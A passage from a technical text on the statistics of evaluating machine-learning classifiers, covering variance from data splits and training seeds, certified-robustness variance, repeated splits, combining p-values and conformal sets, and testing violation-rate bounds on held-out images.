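The first term is the average variance within a split. The three rows have variances of 8.7, 8.7 and 32.7, which average 16.7. The second term is the variance of the split means 40, 50 and 60, which is 66.7. The sum is 83.3, the variance of all nine counts, so 80% of the variance lies between splits.

She can divide the 16.7 into two parts. The means of the three training seeds have a variance of 10.7, so some seeds did better on average across the splits. The remaining 6.0 is interaction, meaning that some seeds did better or worse on particular splits than the seed and split averages would predict.

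These figures describe only the nine classifiers. To estimate the variance among all possible splits and seeds, she divides by the number of independent differences instead of the number of values, as in any sample variance, and subtracts the interaction left in each mean. The estimated interaction variance is 54/4 = 13.5. The split means have a sample variance of 100. Each mean averages three runs, so she subtracts a third of 13.5, which leaves 95.5. The same correction for training seeds gives 16 − 4.5 = 11.5. The standard deviations are about 9.8 violations for the split, 3.4 for the training seed and 3.7 for the interaction.

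*Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026), which classifies nodes in networks, such as web pages or users, reports results for every combination of ten splits and three training seeds on each of five datasets. The standard deviation of scores was 0.25 to 0.50 points across seeds on a fixed split and 0.56 to 1.00 points across splits. The paper concludes that error bars from ten splits with one fixed seed capture the dominant source of variation.

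The minesweeper dataset complicates this. Its scores varied by 0.50 points across seeds on a fixed split. If those differences were independent from split to split, averaging over ten splits would shrink them to about 0.16 points. But the averages for the three seeds had a standard deviation of 0.47, so a seed that did well on one split tended to do well on all ten. Repeating the splits with only one seed would miss this variation.

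In their PAG experiments, Blohm and colleagues trained one network per fold for each training method and measured it several times. The repeated measurements let them separate measurement noise from other sources of variation, but with only one network per fold, they couldn't separate the effect of the fold's images from the effect of the training run. Most of the violations on their test images fell in one split, and either the images or the training run could have been the cause.

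Reveron-Fonseca extended the crossed model to include noise in measurement. For S training seeds, n images and R repeated measurements of each, the variance of the average result is, in the engineer's terms:

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(seed × image)/(S·n) + σ²(noise)/(S·n·R) + σ²(image)/n

The last term arises because some images are harder for every classifier. It doesn't depend on S, so adding training seeds can't reduce it. If ten classifiers all fail on the same 50 images, we learn no more about new images by averaging their results than by measuring one of them.

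*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) measured this limit on simulated data. With twenty training runs on one frozen split, the error estimate for a small neural network was about as precise as it would have been with a test set 2.1 times larger. The twenty runs did not make the estimate more precise for ridge regression, which gives the same model every time.

The choice of summary also affects how noisy the results are. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory on 30 seeds each and replayed every trained agent three times. About ten seeds per method would detect a 10-point gap in final success. But many researchers report only whether an agent's score passed a threshold during training. In this experiment, 76% of the variance in that pass-or-fail result was evaluation noise, and detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred seeds. The engineer therefore has a reason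 to record each violation count, not just whether the bound came out below 5%.

### The noise floor

Part of the variance between splits would exist even if every classifier had exactly the same true violation rate. At a rate of 5%, the count among 1,000 independent images varies with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.69 percentage points

or 6.9 violations. This is a variance of 47.5, about half of the 95.5 she estimated for her splits. Two equally robust classifiers, each measured on its own 1,000 images, will typically differ by about a point.

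If she measures all her classifiers on the same images, the noise between seeds depends on which images they fail on. Suppose the same 50 images are violations for every training seed. The count is then always 50, with no spread at all. If instead each image is a violation for a random 5% of seeds, independently of the other images, the standard deviation is 0.69 points again. In general, if image i is a violation for a share qᵢ of seeds and these failures are independent, the variance of the observed rate is

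(1/n²) · Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

which is never larger than the binomial figure. Any spread beyond this means that some classifiers really are better than others.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) used this comparison to explain why accuracy varies between runs. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the data, changing only the seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance, with a small correction, leaves a standard deviation between runs of 0.033 points for accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

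Jordan also checked this directly by scoring the networks on two halves of the test images. The quarter of networks that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Choosing a lucky seed would therefore have gained almost nothing on new data.

Real differences in accuracy were larger in some cases. After only four passes through the data, they had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large, a language model, on a small task, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Real differences were also larger when the test images came from a different distribution from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

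### Ten networks with nearly equal accuracy

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao asked whether robustness varies as little as accuracy. They trained ten small networks on MNIST with different seeds, and ten more to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs, allowing five minutes for each. They then compared how many of the first 50 and of the last 50 inputs the verifier had certified for each network.

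Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the MNIST networks and 0.198 points across the Mars networks. The certified shares varied much more. The "sampling noise" column gives the binomial standard deviation for 100 inputs, which is the largest that independent failures could produce.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Sampling noise, at most | Correlation between halves |
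|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.416 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.455 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.576 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 0.733 |

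On MNIST the differences between seeds are real. They are several times larger than sampling noise, and the networks that did well on one half of the inputs also did well on the other. Jordan found the opposite for accuracy. An engineer could gain a lot by choosing the best of these networks, as long as she computed its bound on images she hadn't used to choose it.

Between perturbation sizes 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share fell by 59 points, or about 30 points for each 0.001. The standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in the perturbation size that a network withstands, roughly 14% of 0.007. The seeds would look much more alike if Le and Cao had reported a typical radius for each network.

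On the Mars images, Le and Cao take the low correlations as a sign that a seed's good result on some inputs may not carry over to others. But each half has only 50 inputs, too few to show this. At a correlation of 0.311, about 69% of the variance in each half is noise. With 1,000 similar inputs in each half, that noise variance would shrink twentyfold, and the correlation would be about 0.90. The correlation is also very uncertain with only ten networks, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79. The data are therefore compatible with a seed's advantage carrying over well or not at all.

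The stopping rule also makes the contrast with accuracy look larger than it is. Each MNIST run stopped when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, and each Mars run stopped at 84%. This forces the accuracies to be nearly equal, so their small spread is weak evidence of how much training normally varies. The rule may also have made some networks train longer than others, which can change their robustness. The 100 verified inputs were among the test images used to decide when to stop.

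Le and Cao then argue that recent progress in certified robustness is unconvincing. They collected the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the largest standard deviations in Le and Cao's own experiments. For MNIST, a chi-square test strongly supported a true standard deviation above 9.85 points. For Mars, it supported one above 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.046, but not one above 9.85. The Mars test used, of the six perturbation sizes, the one with the largest spread, and correcting for that choice would make the result insignificant.

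The larger problem is that they used ordinary training, while the papers propose methods designed to produce robust networks. Results from such methods can vary far less from seed to seed. One example is certified training, which optimizes a provable bound on the network's worst-case error. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, used three seeds per method. On MNIST at size 0.1, more than ten times the sizes in the table, two methods certified about 98% of images, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 points. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), one of the 11 papers, trained each of its MNIST models five times and found very small deviations in verified error. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that an interval of two standard deviations would not have changed its conclusions.

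Certified training isn't always stable, though. The 2019 paper introduced its method partly because the results of an older one, interval bound propagation, could vary a lot between initializations. Poor tuning of older methods can also make progress look larger than it is, and running more seeds wouldn't reveal this. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that earlier researchers had often tuned existing methods poorly, and that the gains of recent years were less pronounced when every method was tuned carefully.

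### Seeds in language models

Language models often choose their words at random, which adds noise to the measurement. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each without retraining them. The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 15 points, and the variation was largest on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 questions. Averaging many answers to each question greatly reduces this noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), each score on a 30-question test averaged 32 answers per question, and the standard deviation over three sampling seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points.

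*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to split the variance in such tests into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness in the model's answers. When two models answer the same questions, the part from random answers is typically larger. Researchers can reduce it by asking each question more times, which takes more computing time but requires no new questions.

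How much the training seed matters depends on the stage of training. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes from scratch with ten seeds each and found them largely stable. Fine-tuning can be less stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned with five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. On the most variable task, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.3 points. No seed was best across tasks.

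In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the sampling error for a test of 1,000 items was 3.4 points either way, and the variation from retraining was roughly twice as large. The models always gave their most likely answer, so randomness in choosing answers could not have contributed to that variation. The researchers had been interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the differences between two runs of the same recipe.

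Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without an extra first stage of training. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds, and the extra stage added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown either a loss or a gain.

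Retraining the largest models several times is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints of one training run, as an indication of noise. Those checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their training, so this measurement can't replace a comparison between independent runs.

### How many seeds are enough

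The engineer needs only one training seed for a guarantee about the classifier she deploys. She needs more to estimate how much retraining would change the result, and a handful gives only a rough answer. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation lies within these multiples of her estimate with 95% confidence:

| Training seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
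| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

With five seeds and an estimated standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 points. *CTBENCH* used only three seeds, which raises the upper limit to 6.3 times the estimate. Its estimate is 0.05 points, so the limit is still only about 0.3, far below what Le and Cao measured for ordinary training. Their estimate of 28.9 points from ten seeds gives an interval of 20 to 53. A quantity between 0 and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, so the normal distribution that these intervals assume is a poor fit there.

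If she wants to compare two training methods, the number of seeds depends on the gap she hopes to detect. Reveron-Fonseca uses a standard approximation for methods that share their seeds:

number of seeds ≈ 7.85 · V / gap²

If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 1 point from seed to seed, a researcher needs about 8 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1 point at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting half a point with the same probability takes about 32 seeds.

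A standard deviation also gives little information about rare bad runs. When Dufour and colleagues varied only the data order, most image generators scored almost the same and a few did much worse. If one run in 20 is bad, the engineer has a 77% chance of seeing no bad runs with five seeds. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of training runs go wrong, she would need 59 independent runs on the same training data with no bad ones.

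## Combining results from several seeds

Suppose the engineer trains five classifiers on the same training split, each with its own training seed, and finds ten violations for each on the same 1,000 verification images. She can't pool these as 50 violations in 5,000 measurements, because the binomial bound requires independent images and she has only 1,000. Pooling would wrongly lower the bound from 1.7% to about 1.3%.

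A subtler version of this mistake is to divide the standard deviation across m seeds by √m and call that the standard error. This would be correct if every seed used fresh data.

### Repeated splits share their images

Now suppose she draws ten random splits of her 8,000 images, each with 1,600 for verification and 6,400 for training. Two of these verification splits share 320 images on average, so a few unusually fragile images can raise several results at once. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out how to allow for this. If J results each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

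σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

More repeats shrink only the part that is divided by J. The spread between results doesn't reveal the rest, because correlated results move together. On average, their sample variance S² is only σ²(1 − ρ). In terms of S², the variance of the average is therefore

(1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) · S²

The correlation ρ is hard to estimate from one dataset, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the verification split's share of the data. With n₁ training and n₂ verification images, ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁. For the engineer, the factor in front of S² is then 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 instead of the usual 0.1, so her standard error should be √3.5, or about 1.9, times the usual one.

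The table shows what happens as she adds repeats with a 20% verification split. The last column assumes that the results are normally distributed and that the approximation is exact.

| Repeats | Naive standard error | Corrected standard error | True coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 S | 0.76 S | 92% |
| 10 | 0.32 S | 0.59 S | 74% |
| 30 | 0.18 S | 0.53 S | 51% |
| 100 | 0.10 S | 0.51 S | 30% |
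| 1,000 | 0.03 S | 0.50 S | 10% |

More repeats make the naive interval worse. It keeps narrowing around an average that still depends on which 8,000 images she happened to collect.

The approximation assumes that the error on an image depends on the image and the size of the training set, but not on which images were in that set, so it can be too high or too low. Nadeau and Bengio tested it on small samples from a letter-recognition dataset. With 15 repeats, the uncorrected test rejected true null hypotheses far more often than its nominal 10%. In the setting it was designed for, the corrected test rejected them at about the nominal rate or slightly less often. Using more than 15 repeats hardly improved its ability to detect real differences.

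Using k folds avoids overlap between verification splits, but the results are still dependent, because each fold is also training data for the models tested on the other folds. Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, prove that no formula based on the errors from one k-fold run gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of their average for every data distribution. That variance is a weighted sum of three quantities: the variance of a single error, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and the covariance of two errors in different folds. Each quantity can be estimated from the errors only with the square of the unknown mean error added to it. The squared mean would cancel only if the three weights added up to zero, but they add up to one.

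Repeating the folds on the same images does not solve this, since the new runs are not independent of the old ones. The bias can also be large. When Bengio and Grandvalet added outliers to simulated data, the covariance between folds contributed about as much to the variance as the individual errors did. The Nadeau-Bengio correction is therefore a sensible guess rather than a guarantee.

### Every model, or one of them at random

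Guarantees for several models are easier to get than a standard error, provided she decides which models the claim is about.

To cover all m models at once, she divides δ by m, as she did when choosing among several classifiers. This works however strongly the results depend on one another. With five models, it raises the bound for a model with ten violations in 1,000 images from 1.7% to 2.0%.

In the PAG experiments, five folds with five repeats of the verification would give 25 maps. If each map had a 1% probability of failure, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 25%. A sample only about 10% larger would bring that chance back down to 1%.

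She may instead want a claim about a model drawn at random from the m models. The probability that a randomly drawn model fails on a new image is the average of the m violation rates, so she can bound it by averaging the m bounds. She should still compute each bound at δ/m, since one false bound could make the average false. She can average marginal guarantees without this correction.

If all the models share a training split and a verification split, the evaluator can bound their average violation rate without dividing δ among them. For each verification image, she picks one of the models at random and records only whether that model fails. These outcomes are independent, and each is a violation with probability equal to the average rate, so the ordinary binomial bound applies.

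### Combining p-values

A researcher may have a p-value from each split. In the engineer's case, this could be the probability of seeing as few violations as she did if the true rate were 5%. A small p-value is evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

Averaging these p-values does not produce a valid p-value, but doubling the average does, whatever the dependence between them. Solari and Djordjilović (2021), in *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*, credit the result to a 1982 paper by Rüschendorf. A short proof uses the function g(p) = max(0, 2 − p/t), where t is any threshold up to one half. If the average p-value is at most t, then g of the average is at least 1. Because g is convex, the average of the g values is also at least 1. For a single p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected value of g is

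∫ (2 − p/t) dp from 0 to 2t = 4t − 2t = 2t

The average p-value is at most t with probability at most 2t. This follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level c with probability at most μ/c.

For example, five splits with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 have an average of 0.03. The combined p-value is twice that, 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level even though four of the five are. To reject at level α, the average must be at most α/2. *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2024) gives the threshold as 2α, which appears to be a slip.

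Each split produces a different classifier, so the combined test's null hypothesis is that all five have violation rates of at least 5%. A significant result would show only that at least one has a rate below 5%.

### Voting on prediction sets

A majority vote can combine prediction sets from different splits. Suppose each of K classifiers gives a set of possible labels for a new image, and each set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The combined set keeps every label that appears in more than half of the K sets.

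Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) prove in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that this set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − 2α. Let φₖ be 1 if set k misses the true label and 0 otherwise. Each φₖ has an expected value of at most α, and so does their average. The majority vote excludes the true label only if at least half of the sets miss it, which means the average is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most α/(1/2) = 2α.

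The argument doesn't require the sets to be independent. For an odd K the limit improves slightly, to 2αK/(K + 1), which is 16.7% for five sets with α = 10%. Gasparin and Ramdas describe a worst case that reaches this limit, in which either all the sets contain the true label or a bare majority miss it. The vote would be more reliable than any single set if the sets were independent, because a majority would rarely miss the label together, and exactly as reliable as one set if all K were identical.

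Sets from independently drawn random splits are exchangeable if the engineer treats every split alike. Gasparin and Ramdas show that she can then get a smaller set with the same guarantee. She puts the sets in order and keeps a label only if more than half of the sets so far contain it after the first set, after the second, and so on. With five sets, a label must be in both of the first two and in at least one of the next two, and the fifth makes no difference. She can also stop adding sets once the result settles, without weakening the guarantee. If the sets aren't exchangeable, she can get the same guarantee by putting them in random order first.

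Combining the sets by vote makes the result depend less on one split, but lowers the guarantee to 1 − 2α. Choosing one of the K sets at random would keep the full 1 − α, but the result would still depend on which split was chosen. A 90% guarantee from a vote among many splits therefore requires building each set for 95%. Solari and Djordjilović tried this with 51 splits of 200 examples from a dataset on crime rates and found the combined intervals too conservative to compete with those from a single split. Under an extra assumption about how the misses are distributed, the intervals were about as wide as single-split ones and varied much less, but that assumption can't be guaranteed in general. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Zhang, 2025) avoids splitting altogether for learning algorithms whose predictions provably change little when one example is added.

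A researcher can't combine robustness radii from several seeds by a vote, as she could with predicted labels, because each classifier has its own radius, while the true label is the same for all of them.

### When to stop adding splits

Repeats can't replace data, but they can stop the choice of split from deciding the result. Ritzwoller and Romano give an example from a study of party primaries in Sierra Leone, which had data on 390 candidates and 48 characteristics of each. The study used the lasso, a form of regression that drops variables by setting their coefficients to zero. Researchers usually choose how strict the lasso is by cross-validation. When Ritzwoller and Romano reran a tenfold cross-validation on the same data with different random partitions, the lasso selected 14 variables in more than a fifth of the partitions and none in more than another fifth.

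They propose a rule for when to stop. The researcher chooses a tolerance ξ and an error rate β, keeps drawing new splits, and updates the average after each one. She stops when the estimated variance of that average, S²/g after g splits, is at most

½ · (ξ/z)²

where z is 1.96 for β = 5%. The factor of one half is there because the rule compares two researchers who work separately on the same data, and the difference between their averages has twice the variance of one average. If both follow the rule, their results differ by more than ξ with a probability close to β, provided ξ is small. This requires no assumption about the data. The results may also vary for reasons other than the split, such as the training seed.

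Suppose the engineer's violation rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between splits, and she wants two such averages to agree within 0.1 points. She needs

g ≥ 2 · (1.96 × 0.5/0.1)² ≈ 192 splits

A tolerance ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many splits. In three economics applications, Ritzwoller and Romano needed between about 860 and 2,800 splits on average to make p-values reproducible within 0.001 or 0.01. Running that many splits is feasible for a lasso or a random forest, but rarely for a neural network. In the Sierra Leone example, two repetitions of the stabilized procedure selected the same 14 variables with probability 99.9%.

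The rule rightly uses the naive standard error, which measures how far the average would move if someone drew new splits of the same images, not how far it is from the truth. After 192 splits, the engineer's naive standard error is 0.04 points, but the corrected one is still 0.25. Another team with the same images would almost certainly report nearly the same number, but both numbers could be half a point off.

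### An interval for the average model

*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) provides a central limit theorem for averages over repeated splits. For large samples, the error of such an average is approximately normal, and the theorem gives its variance. The average estimates the mean performance of the models the researcher actually trained, which is also the expected performance of one of them picked at random.

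If σ² is the variance of a single image's result and n is the total number of images, the variance of the average over M random splits is approximately

(σ²/n) · (1/π + M − 1)/M

where π is the share of images used for verification. With π = 0.2, the second factor is 5 for a single split and 1.4 for ten, and it never falls below 1. Nadeau and Bengio's approximation leads to the same factor. At a violation rate of 5% and 8,000 images, the standard error is about 0.54 points for one split, 0.29 for ten and 0.24 for infinitely many.

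With folds, every image is used for verification equally often, so the factor is 1 from the start. With five folds, five training runs therefore reach a standard error that random splits only approach. Fava recommends using a few folds and repeating the procedure as often as computing time allows.

The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and results that aren't too prone to extreme values. It also assumes that the trained model converges to some fixed model as the data grow. That fixed model can be a bad one, and the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Earlier theorems of this kind required a minimum speed of convergence or a proof that the learning algorithm is stable.

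This condition is mild for many methods, but there is reason to doubt it for neural networks. If two seeds produce classifiers that fail on different images no matter how much data is used, there is no single limit. The ten MNIST networks whose certified shares differed by tens of points had nearly equal accuracy, so similar accuracy is not evidence that the condition holds for robustness. Unlike the binomial bound, the theorem is only approximate for any finite sample.

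Ordinary intervals can also be unreliable for comparing two methods. To find out whether a new method beats an old one, a researcher would subtract their average results and put an ordinary interval around the difference. If both methods approach the same limit, their results on each image become more alike, so the estimated variance of the difference shrinks toward zero and the interval shrinks with it. The theorem holds only up to small errors, which normally don't matter. Here they can be as large as the interval itself, which may then miss the true difference more often than it should. This can happen when the methods are equally good, which is when the researcher most needs protection against a false discovery.

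For comparisons with a simple baseline, Fava solves this by going back to the separate splits. Each split's model is evaluated on only some of the data, while the baseline uses all of it, so each difference still has a variance that can be estimated. The method tests whether any of the trained models beats the baseline, accounting for correlations between splits, and uses the result to build a valid interval. Fava applied it to predicting which households in Ghana would be poor 13 years later, with a baseline that predicted the same average risk for everyone.

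### Models not yet trained

None of the guarantees so far covers a classifier that the engineer trains next month. To get one that does, she can treat training runs as she has treated images, with the five classifiers as the sample and the sixth as the new example.

If she keeps the training split fixed and draws the seeds independently, the sixth classifier is no more likely than any of the others to be the worst of the six. The chance that its violation rate is higher than those of the other five is therefore at most 1/6. This guarantee is marginal, and a split-conditional one is much weaker. With 95% confidence, she can say only that at most 45% of future seeds would give a classifier worse than the worst of her five.

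The average over all possible seeds is even harder to bound without assumptions. Hoeffding's margin depends on the number of independent runs, so with five seeds it is 55 percentage points, even if she knows each classifier's violation rate exactly. She would need 1,000 training runs to reduce it to 3.9 points. The t-intervals that researchers usually report are much narrower because they assume that results are roughly normally distributed across seeds.

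These claims also hold only for her training split. A claim about what the procedure would do with another hospital's images requires results from several independently collected datasets, not random splits of one dataset. Luo and Barber's impossibility result applies to anyone who can only run the procedure and look at the results.

A researcher who knows how the training works can do more than that. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, ICML 2026) analyzes poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. It treats training as a series of parameter updates, each partly random. The unsafe region is the set of parameter settings where the model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The aim is to show that, for every alteration up to a certain size, training ends outside this region with probability at least ρ.

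The tool is a barrier certificate, a function B of the parameters x and the time t that meets three conditions:

- At the start of training, B is at most 1 − ρ.
- At the end of training, B is at least 1 wherever the parameters are unsafe.
- At every step, the expected value of B does not rise, whatever the attacker does within the limit.

The expected value of B at the end of training is then at most 1 − ρ. If B is never negative, then by Markov's inequality its final value is at least 1 with probability at most 1 − ρ, so training ends in the unsafe region with at most that probability. The guarantee covers future runs because it is about the randomness of training itself, which Taheri and Zamani say existing defenses often overlook.

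The third condition is the difficult one because a network has far too many parameter settings to check. Taheri and Zamani therefore use a neural network as B and verify it with a PAC-style bound. A related paper, *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks* (2025), describes generating data for such a method by training a model on many poisoned datasets and labeling the final parameters safe or unsafe by how far test accuracy has fallen. The certificate therefore still depends on a sample of training runs and, through the labels, on a finite test set. It also concerns accuracy after poisoning, so the engineer could not use it as a bound on her violation rate.

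### Five results, three correct statements

Suppose the engineer's five classifiers, trained with independent seeds on one training split, have the following numbers of violations among the same 1,000 verification images. Each bound has a failure probability of 1%, which is 5% divided by five.

| Training seed | Violations | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2.14% |
| 2 | 8 | 1.73% |
| 3 | 18 | 3.04% |
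| 4 | 10 | 2.00% |
| 5 | 13 | 2.40% |

Pooling the results as 60 violations in 5,000 measurements would give a bound of 1.49%, which she can't justify. She can make any of these three statements instead.

With a failure probability of 5%, all five classifiers have violation rates within their respective bounds. She can then deploy the second classifier and quote 1.73%, even though she chose it for its result.

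If she draws one of the five classifiers at random, its expected violation rate is the average over the five. With a failure probability of 5%, that average is at most 2.26%, the average of the five bounds. If she had picked a classifier at random for each image and counted 12 violations, the bound would be 1.94%.

A sixth classifier, trained on the same training split with a new seed, will have a violation rate of at most 3.04%, the largest of the five bounds, with probability at least 78%. Its rate can exceed that bound only if it is worse than all five other classifiers, which has probability at most 1/6, or if at least one of the five bounds is false, which has probability at most 5%. The 78% is a marginal guarantee, averaged over seeds and verification images.

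## Checking the guarantee on the test split

The proofs of the engineer's bounds assume three things she can't prove: future images are drawn the same way as the verification images, the oracle measures radii correctly, and her code implements the theorem. She set aside 2,000 test images at the start to check whether the bounds hold in practice.

The test split is a poor check on the oracle. If her attack overestimates the radii of the verification images, it will probably overestimate those of the test images too, and the results on the two sets will match. She needs a second oracle to detect this error. If she used an attack, she can run a stronger one on the test images. If she used a verifier, she can attack each test image within the radius that the verifier certified, and a single flip proves that the verifier or her use of it is wrong. Blohm and colleagues measured their test images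 with the same oracle that had produced the guarantee, so their test could expose mismatched images or faulty code, but not an attack that was too weak.

She can check most of the code before she uses the test images by running it on cases with known answers. In *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) compute conformal thresholds from fewer human-checked labels. Before their reported runs, they tested their code on tied scores, empty candidate lists and calibration sets too small to give a threshold. They also compared every method with an independent implementation on small problems.

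### A false bound or an unlucky test

The classifier with ten violations in 1,000 verification images has a bound of 1.69%. If the engineer finds 40 violations among the 2,000 test images, the test rate is 2.0%, which is above the bound, but the bound may still be true. If the true rate were exactly 1.69%, 16% of test splits would contain 40 violations or more.

She therefore should choose a cutoff that allows for chance variation in the test split before she looks at the test results. If the true violation rate were 1.69%, she would see 45 or more violations about 4% of the time, so she could treat a count of 45 or more as evidence that the bound is false. The table shows how often this test would detect a classifier that is worse than its bound.

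| True violation rate | Chance of 45 or more violations in 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.69% | 4% |
| 2.0% | 23% |
| 2.5% | 78% |
| 3.0% | 98% |

When bad luck makes a bound false, the bound is usually only slightly too low. With a true rate of 3%, fewer than one verification split in 40,000 would contain at most ten violations. The test will miss most bounds that are false through bad luck, because it has little chance of detecting a true rate of 2%. It is much better at detecting the large errors that leaks and bugs can cause.

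### 230 runs on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues tested their PAG guarantees on four network architectures. They trained each one on five folds, once with standard training and once with adversarial training, giving 40 networks. Each fold held out 12,000 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They verified each network three to five times with different sampling seeds, and used both oracles on the small feedforward networks. The 230 runs took about two weeks on one desktop machine. The shortest runs took 12 seconds on average and the longest about five hours.

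Each run produced a map M, the staircase that gives a radius for every confidence level up to κ_max. Blohm and colleagues then applied two checks, using the same 10,000 test images for every network trained on that dataset:

- For each confidence level κ, they took the test images with at least that confidence and computed the share with a radius below M(κ). The highest share at any level should be at most ε/p_min, which is 1% for PGD and 5% for auto_LiRPA.
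- They counted the test images that lie below the map at their own confidence. The limit is 10,000 · ε images for each step of the map, or one image per step for PGD.

The table gives the worst result in each configuration.

| Network | Training | Oracle | Consistent runs | Highest share | Most images below the map | Steps in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, MNIST | Standard | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 0% | 0 | 13–15 |
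| Feedforward, MNIST | Adversarial | auto_LiRPA | 25 of 25 | 0.13% | 7 | 6–9 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | Standard | auto_LiRPA | 15 of 15 | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| ConvBig, MNIST | Adversarial | auto_LiRPA | 13 of 15 | 0.34% | 44 | 3–4 |
| Feedforward, MNIST | Standard | PGD | 25 of 25 | 0.02% | 2 | 38–46 |
| Feedforward, MNIST | Adversarial | PGD | 19 of 25 | 1.65% | 4 | 14–22 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Standard | PGD | 17 of 25 | 0.14% | 8 | 3 |
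| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | PGD | 25 of 25 | 0.15% | 4 | 24–42 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Standard | PGD | 25 of 25 | 0% | 0 | 4–5 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | PGD | 22 of 25 | 1.70% | 9 | 26–60 |

In total, 211 runs were consistent with the guarantee and 19 were not. In those 19, usually only a handful of test images fell below the map. The networks range from 39,000 to about 9.5 million parameters, and the largest network had no inconsistent runs with standard training and three with adversarial training.

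Two of the exceptions come from an arithmetic slip. For auto_LiRPA, ε is 0.0025, so the second check should allow 25 images per step, not the 10 that Blohm and colleagues used. A ConvBig map with three steps therefore has a limit of 75 images, and no run had more than 44. With this correction, 213 runs are consistent and 17 are not.

The nine exceptions for the adversarially trained feedforward and VGG11 networks come from the first check, and they are weak evidence that the guarantee was false. Near κ_max, a network classifies only about 130 of the 10,000 test images with enough confidence for them to count, so two violations are enough to exceed the 1% limit. Two or more would occur 37% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1%, and 14% of the time if it were 0.5%. The highest share in the table, 1.7%, could be two images out of 118. Rejecting the limit at the usual 5% significance level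 would take four violations out of 130. Taking the highest share over all confidence levels makes a chance exception even more likely.

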